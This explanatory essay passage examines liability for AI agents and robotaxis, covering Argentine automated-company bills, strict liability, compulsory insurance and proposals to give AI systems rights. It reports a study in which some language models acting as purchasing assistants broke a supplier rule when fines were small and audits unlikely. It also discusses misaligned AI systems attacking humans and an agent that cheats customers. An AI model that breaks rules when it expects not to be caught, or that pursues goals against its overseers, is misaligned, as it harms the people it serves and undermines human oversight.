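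Milei's comparison with "no protection at all" holds only for an AI agent that nobody owns. Where an AI system has an owner, the new legal form could shield that person from liability, much as Chesterman and Kalantry warn that personhood for the AI system itself would. Milei could fairly reply that ordinary companies already shield their owners, but those companies usually also have managers whom a court can question and sometimes punish.

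Milei also finds a contradiction in Harari's position. Harari wrote that an AI would do everything it could to avoid bankruptcy, which would be its equivalent of death. Milei infers that it would stay within the law and take fewer risks than a human. The inference is weak because a firm desperate to survive may hide its losses or cheat its customers if it expects not to be caught. Bankruptcy also ends the company but leaves the software intact, so anyone with a copy can immediately register a new company.

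Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, sided with Harari and wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop, according to The Next Web. That is an argument against making the agent itself a person, but Article 14 of the Argentine draft instead makes the company answer for the agent.

### What a victim could collect

Suppose an investor puts $5,000 into an automated company that resells concert tickets. Its AI agent sells $50,000 worth of tickets that do not exist. Before anyone complains, the company pays the investor $40,000 as profit, which leaves it with $15,000. The buyers can attach that sum, as Milei promises, and recover 30 cents on the dollar. To get more, they would have to persuade a court to disregard the company or to order the investor to return the payment. If the investor had run the same agent without a company, the buyers could have claimed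 the whole $50,000 from the investor.

An LLC without members is different because it has no owner to receive profits. Its income would stay in the company until the software spent it. Few people would probably put much money into a company that can never pay them a return, though a philanthropist might, or a criminal who wanted distance from the business. Others could fund it and take a share of the income in another form, for example by licensing the software to the company for a monthly fee. They would then be creditors, competing with the victims for whatever money was left. The rival Argentine bill tries to prevent this by requiring companies to identify the human who ultimately controls or benefits from them, regardless of any layers in between.

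| Arrangement | Who would fund it | What a victim could reach |
|---|---|---|
| No registered company | Owner or partners | Everything the owner or partners have |
| US LLC without members (untested) | Someone who wants no return, or takes it as fees | The company's assets; its creator, if personally at fault |
| Argentina, automated company in the government's draft | Members, who expect profits | The company's assets; members, if a court disregards the company |
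| Argentina, DAO in the government's bill | Token holders or the promoter | The organization's assets; the promoter, for obligations of its formation |
| Argentina, rival bill | Members, whom the company must identify | The company's assets; insurance above a threshold; members and managers who left the officer's post vacant |

Limited liability does not protect people from the consequences of their own wrongs. Someone who built the ticket agent knowing it would sell fakes could be liable in every row. Cases are more difficult when the founder was merely careless, or when the agent learned to cheat long after the founder had left.

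The word "Automatizada" in a company's name warns banks, landlords and suppliers, who can protect themselves by asking a human to guarantee its debts before they deal with it. A cyclist hit by one of the company's delivery robots has no such opportunity.

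## Which allocation of responsibility gives the strongest incentive to build safe systems?

Every rule described so far makes somebody pay when an AI system does harm, and whoever expects to pay has a reason to prevent that harm. Economists who study accident law recommend making whoever can reduce the harm most cheaply pay for it. For a robotaxi that misreads traffic lights, that is almost always the company behind the software. Passengers cannot retrain the software, and a cyclist can do little beyond using lights and watching the junction.

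The principle is harder to apply when several parties could each prevent the same harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a party with nothing at stake will invest too little in prevention. The software firm behind the bakery's AI agent would have little at stake if a liability cap left the bakery with most of the loss from the 40,000 cups.

The aim is to encourage precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent, not to eliminate every accident. Under a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, a defendant is careless for omitting a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). For AI systems, *Operational Agency* counts content filters, human approval and limits on launching other agents among the burdens.

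### One fleet and one redesign

Suppose a company builds 4,000 self-driving cars and runs them as robotaxis, and the cars cause $12 million of harm a year. A redesign would cost the company $4 million a year and prevent half of that harm, or $6 million, so the company ought to adopt it.

Careful human drivers would have avoided $7 million of the $12 million in harm, for example by stopping at red lights. The other $5 million comes from crashes they could not have avoided, such as hitting a child who runs out from behind a van. The redesign mainly helps the cars respond to people hidden from view. It removes $4 million of the harm that human drivers could not have avoided and $2 million of the harm they could have.

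The table shows what the company would pay each year under different rules, assuming that it cares only about money.

| Rule | Cost without the redesign | Cost with the redesign | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, all harm claimed | $12m | $4m + $6m = $10m | Redesign |
| Negligence, judged against a careful human | $7m | $4m + $5m = $9m | No redesign |
| Design-defect claims, half of which succeed | $3m | $4m | No redesign |
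| Software as a separate legal person with $3m | $3m | $4m + $3m = $7m | No redesign |
| Strict liability, 40 percent of harm claimed | $4.8m | $4m + $2.4m = $6.4m | No redesign |

Strict liability works in the first row because the company pays an amount equal to the harm it causes. It also does not push the company to take precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. If the redesign cost $7 million, the company would pay $13 million with it and $12 million without it, so it would rightly choose not to redesign the cars.

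The redesign prevents $6 million of harm, but under a human standard it reduces the company's liability by only $2 million. The "computer driver" rule that Koopman and Widen propose would therefore give companies a strong reason to stop their vehicles from running red lights, but a weak one to make them safer than a careful human driver. Their proposal would keep defect claims available, which could cover some of the difference.

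A defect claim covers the $6 million of harm that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented. If every such claim succeeded, the company would spend $4 million on the redesign to avoid paying $6 million in damages. Once fewer than two thirds succeed, the redesign costs more than it saves the company. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a drift in design-defect law toward negligence, which makes a success rate that low more likely.

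Courts may also not know which alternatives exist. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, doubts that judges could set good standards for whether sensors should detect black ice or how long a company should test a new material. Strict liability avoids this problem because it gives the company a reason to make every worthwhile improvement, whether or not a court knows about it.

If the software is a separate legal person with $3 million, the company can lose at most that sum, which is less than the redesign would cost. Chesterman and Kalantry's warning about personhood as a shield applies even if the company never goes to court, because the cap on its losses weakens its incentive to redesign the system.

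The last row matters because many injured people never claim. If only 40 percent of harm is claimed, even strict liability does not lead the company to redesign. The share would have to exceed two thirds. Courts could multiply damages by 2.5 to make up for unclaimed harm, which is one economic argument for punitive damages. Better evidence would also help. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that inadequate or selectively kept logs should count as evidence of a design defect, which would give companies a reason to build reliable record-keeping into their systems.

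Liability also affects how much people use a machine. Wagner's *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?* cites Shavell's 1980 result that negligence and strict liability can both induce proper care, but only strict liability also influences how much of the activity people do. Under the human standard, robotaxi fares don't cover the $5 million of harm that no careful driver could have avoided. Rides are then too cheap, and people take more of them than they would if fares covered all the harm.

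### When the owner pays

Now suppose the company sells its 4,000 cars to private buyers, and the law makes owners liable, as Iowa's failed bill would have done. Each car causes an average of $3,000 in harm a year. The redesign adds $1,000 a year to the cost of a car and cuts the owner's expected liability by $1,500.

A buyer who knew this would pay the extra $1,000. But a buyer who cannot tell the designs apart sees only that one car costs more. The company would lose sales by improving its cars, so it does not redesign them. An insurer could solve the problem by charging owners $3,000 a year for the old design and $1,500 for the new one, but only if it had enough claims data to tell the designs apart.

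If the maker is liable instead, buyers do not need to know anything about safety to choose the safer car. The maker has to recover its expected damages through the price, so the old design costs buyers an extra $3,000 a year and the safer new one an extra $2,500.

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, prove a general version of this result. They propose that a negligent operator should pay for an accident, a negligent victim should bear their own loss, and the manufacturer should pay if both were careful. To minimize the sum of its research spending and expected damages, the manufacturer then spends on research until the last dollar prevents one dollar of harm, which is also the best level of spending for society.

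Guerra and colleagues place responsibility on the manufacturer because it can pass incentives on to operators, while operators have no easy way to pass them back. A manufacturer can record how much each customer uses a robot and charge a fee per mile or per operation. Customers then use the robot less when the risk is high. The manufacturer also has a reason to retire dangerous older models, perhaps by offering free upgrades or leasing the robots instead of selling them. This approach fails if the manufacturer has gone out of business, so they suggest safety inspections and treating the use of an obsolete robot as negligence.

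The model assumes a human operator who can be careless, and it excludes fully autonomous robots. For an empty robotaxi, the rule amounts to strict liability for the maker, with a defense if the victim was careless.

The rule works less well when a human shares control, because the manufacturer pays nothing if the operator was negligent and so has less reason to make the system safer. The model predicts that operators will take proper care, but real operators tend to stop monitoring a machine that usually works, as investigators found after Uber's crash in Tempe. A manufacturer could therefore save money by letting inattentive operators bear the liability.

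### Damages paid to the state

Strict liability looks less effective when two self-driving cars hit each other. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, imagines that passengers A and B each lose $25,000 in such a crash. Under strict liability, the maker of A's car pays B, and the maker of B's car pays A. Each maker recovers its expected damages from its own customers, so a crash costs A only $25,000 in fees, half of the $50,000 total harm.

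Without any liability, A pays no fee but bears a $25,000 loss. The cost to A is the same, so A has the same reason to demand a safe car. Shavell concludes that strict liability for manufacturers would not improve safety if all cars drove themselves.

Suppose a better sensor costs $400 and reduces the chance of this crash by one percentage point. The sensor would prevent $500 of harm on average, so A should buy it. But it would save A only $250, with or without strict liability.

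Shavell proposes making the manufacturer pay the $25,000 to the state instead of to the victim. A then pays $25,000 in fees and bears a $25,000 loss, so a crash costs A the full $50,000. The sensor now saves A $500 and is worth buying. Shavell would leave compensation to the insurance that people buy for their own injuries and property, which he considers cheaper than lawsuits.

This scheme gives A and B a reason to hide the crash, since together they would avoid $50,000 in payments. Shavell would require the cars' electronic systems to report accidents automatically. Guerra and colleagues object that victims who receive nothing have no reason to sue, and that compensating them is a proper aim of the law. Without reliable reporting, the state would collect payment for only a fraction of the harm, as in the last row of the table.

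Shavell's comparison also depends on buyers knowing how safe each car is. Without liability, a manufacturer improves its cars only if buyers will pay for the improvement. Strict liability gives the manufacturer a direct incentive, so if buyers know little about safety, it should lead to safer cars than no liability would.

Neither difficulty matters much in the cyclist's case. A robotaxi company suffers little harm when its car hits her, so compensating her makes it pay for nearly all the harm. Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability, with a defense for the victim's own carelessness, may work tolerably well when the injurer and the victim are engaged in different activities. Robotaxis will share the roads with cyclists, pedestrians and human drivers for decades, so the case for paying the state applies mostly to a more distant future.

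### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can restore the incentive when the party that owes damages has little money. Suppose the robotaxi software is still a separate legal person with $3 million, but the law requires insurance for everything it might owe, and the company pays the premium. An insurer that priced by risk and had no overheads would charge $12 million a year for the old design and $6 million for the new one, so the company would redesign the cars.

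The cover has to be large. If the insurance and the software's own money came to only $9 million a year, the company would pay $9 million without the redesign and $10 million with it. It is just as important that premiums reflect each fleet's risk, because an insurer that charged every fleet the same premium would leave the company with the cost of the redesign and none of the savings. Insurers will not charge for harm that nobody claims, so insurance would not fix the problem in the last row of the table.

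The clearest evidence that risk-based insurance prices lead owners to reduce risk comes from fuel tanks under US gas stations. Several states used public funds to clean up leaks. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, found that when one state closed its fund and tank owners turned to private insurance, leaks fell by more than 20 percent. Over eight years, this prevented more than 3,000 leaks and saved over $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental harm, or about $130,000 per leak. The insurers' prices gave owners a reason to close or replace leak-prone tanks before they failed.

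Fines and rules did less well in the same industry. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) find in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that small firms can escape fines by declaring bankruptcy and that firms ignore requirements to manage their risks. More than 30 states still ran public funds when the researchers described their findings in the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents*.

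The tank owners chose safer equipment that already existed, so the study does not show that insurance leads manufacturers to invent safer designs. Corrosion is also slow and well understood, whereas one software update can change the risk of a whole fleet overnight. Evidence about liability without insurance is weaker still. *Automated Driving and Product Liability* (Smith, 2017) calls the effects of product liability on safety and innovation unclear and contested.

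Insurance can also make people less careful, because the insurer will pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers do enough to offset this. They can make customers pay part of each loss, monitor their conduct, refuse to cover firms that ignore safety standards, and fund safety research. But insurers have also underpriced risks to win customers, and some have encouraged customers to avoid liability by hiding information.

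Trout expects insurers to help most with rare catastrophes that harm outsiders, because companies tend to be overconfident about these risks and the damages could exceed their assets. Ordinary liability and the loss of customers already give companies much of the incentive to prevent small or routine product accidents. A large robotaxi company under strict liability would redesign its cars to make them safer even without insurance, and a badly priced policy could weaken that incentive.

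Trout recommends a narrow insurance mandate for developers of the most advanced AI models. It would cover catastrophic harm and encourage a specialized insurer, ideally one owned by the companies it insures. A developer could not meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent, since the money at risk would still be the developer's own. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. The proposal depends on insurers being able to price disasters that have never happened.

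### Could liability keep safer cars off the road?

Strict liability might expose a self-driving car company to such high costs that it never launches its cars. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, describe manufacturers' concern about liability as one of the greatest obstacles to faster deployment and conclude that the concern is justified. If the cars are safer than human drivers, people would die because of the delay.

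Smith explains how manufacturer liability could discourage people from buying self-driving cars even if they are much safer than human-driven ones. Injured people may recover a larger share of their losses from a manufacturer than from an ordinary driver, partly because drivers carry so little insurance. This would raise the price of self-driving cars, while the price of human-driven cars would leave out much of the harm they cause because victims bear it themselves.

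Suppose human drivers covering the same trips as the 4,000 robotaxis would cause $30 million of harm a year, but they and their insurers would pay only $8 million of it. Under strict liability, the robotaxi company spends $10 million on damages and the redesign. Its service looks $2 million more expensive than human driving, although it causes $24 million less harm.

If the $2 million stopped the company from launching, the weaker human standard would be better for safety. Under it, the company would pay $7 million and launch without the redesign, and harm would fall from $30 million to $12 million. So the objection holds when the choice is between a flawed robotaxi service and none at all.

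But the state could help the company launch without giving up the redesign. It could raise insurance requirements for human drivers, which would make the price of human driving reflect more of the harm it causes. Or it could pay the company a fixed $2 million a year. Because the payment would not depend on how many crashes the company's cars caused, the company would still save $2 million by redesigning them.

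Smith also doubts that the extra costs would be prohibitive, and estimates that they would be large but not extraordinary. A driverless car industry would bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie," because it would be responsible for a larger share of fewer crashes. Selling rides instead of cars would spread the costs over many fares and let a company adjust its prices as it learned what its crashes cost.

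Waymo's experience supports Smith. The company has grown to hundreds of thousands of trips a week without any federal limit on its liability. But it is unusually well funded, and smaller companies facing the same liability may have given up.

Uncertainty about damages may deter companies more than the average cost does. Smith argues that a company that cannot predict its damages may delay its launch or set its prices high in case of a year of large damages. The $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla is hard to build into a price. A strict rule requiring companies to pay every victim's actual losses might cost more on average but be easier to insure.

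### Would an AI system respond to penalties?

The argument so far assumes that incentives must act on people and companies. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law could influence advanced AI systems directly by giving them rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. Their proposal is meant to prevent a catastrophic conflict between humans and AI systems at least as capable as people, not traffic accidents.

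Their starting point is a simple game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. The numbers are illustrative:

- If both sides leave each other alone, each gets 3,000.
- If one side attacks and the other does not, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other side gets nothing.
- If both attack, each gets 1,000.

Whatever the other side does, attacking pays more, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

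Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening an AI system with penalties such as fines does not deter it. Its owner can already delete or retrain it, and has a reason to do so if it pursues goals of its own. Such a system therefore expects to lose everything whether or not it breaks the law.

Owning property and making contracts would give an AI system something to protect. For example, people might give the system computing power for its own goals in exchange for a new medicine. Each trade would benefit both sides, and the system would lose all future trades if it attacked humans. Once the system has assets and expects to earn more, the law can also impose duties on it. Salib and Goldstein would recognize its property and contracts only as long as it did not use its wealth to become more dangerous to humans.

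Their argument assumes that the AI system has goals its owners did not intend, thinks strategically about how people will respond, and is moderately powerful. A weak system poses little threat, while an extremely powerful one could attack with almost no losses and has no need to trade. The model also treats all humans as one player and all AI systems as another. Even with trade, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. They argue that legal rights would help by signaling that humans intend to cooperate.

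A penalty also deters an AI system only if the system wants to keep what it might lose. *Governing AI Agents* points out that AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) replies that an agent with goals would need money or computing power to pursue them, so losing these would matter to it even if it felt no fear. The article accepts that nobody yet knows when legal incentives would influence an AI system.

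Penalties on an AI system could at most influence what it chooses to do. The ticket-selling agent might stop inventing tickets if it stood to lose its wallet. But a robotaxi that mistakes a red light for a green one is not choosing to break the law, and fining it would not make it better at recognizing lights. The company can improve the software, so the company needs the incentive.

### What experiments with current models have tested

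*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how twelve language models respond to fines. Each model played a purchasing assistant that was told to keep costs down and had to choose a printer toner supplier under an environmental rule requiring certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying the rule cost an extra $2,400.

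When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models obeyed it every time. When the instructions added a $2,400 fine and described an audit as unlikely, compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 percent for Gemma 4 31B. Five models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, still obeyed every time. With a $7,200 fine and a likely audit, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100 percent.

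Each figure comes from at most 25 attempts, so differences of a few points mean little, but the largest drops are far too big to be chance. Some models did worse with a weak fine than with none. Okamoto and colleagues compare the drops to a well-known study of daycare centers, in which more parents arrived late after the centers introduced a fine. A small penalty can lead people to treat breaking a rule as something they can pay for.

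However, the company was fined, and the model had nothing to lose. The experiment shows that some models take penalties into account when they make decisions for someone else, which matters to businesses that use them, but it does not show that a model would change its behavior to protect its own property.

*Law in Silico* (2025) used a language model to simulate crime in several countries. The simulated crime rates fell as the described punishments became more severe. The model was predicting how people would behave, so its answers reveal little about how it would respond if it faced punishment itself.

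Other researchers have used public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot and may pay to punish or reward one another. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), the best conventional language model contributed an average of 18.71 tokens, about the same as the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier study. But people used punishment 1.66 times as much as rewards, while every model rewarded more than it punished. The paper raises the possibility that the models prefer positive interactions and do not understand deterrence.

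*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also found that AI agents did not punish each other in the way humans do. The agents did not seem to retaliate, since the punishment an agent received in one round was barely correlated with the punishment it gave out in the next (between −0.13 and +0.12).

None of these experiments gave a model lasting property that it could use for goals of its own, so none tests Salib and Goldstein's claim. A direct test would let an agent build up money or computing power over many tasks, take some away when it broke a rule, and measure whether it then obeyed more often, including when it thought nobody was watching. AI Frontiers suggests that companies run by AI agents could soon supply such evidence. But if such a company has human owners, they can replace the software whenever fines reduce their profits, so better behavior might show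 only that the owners had responded to the penalty.
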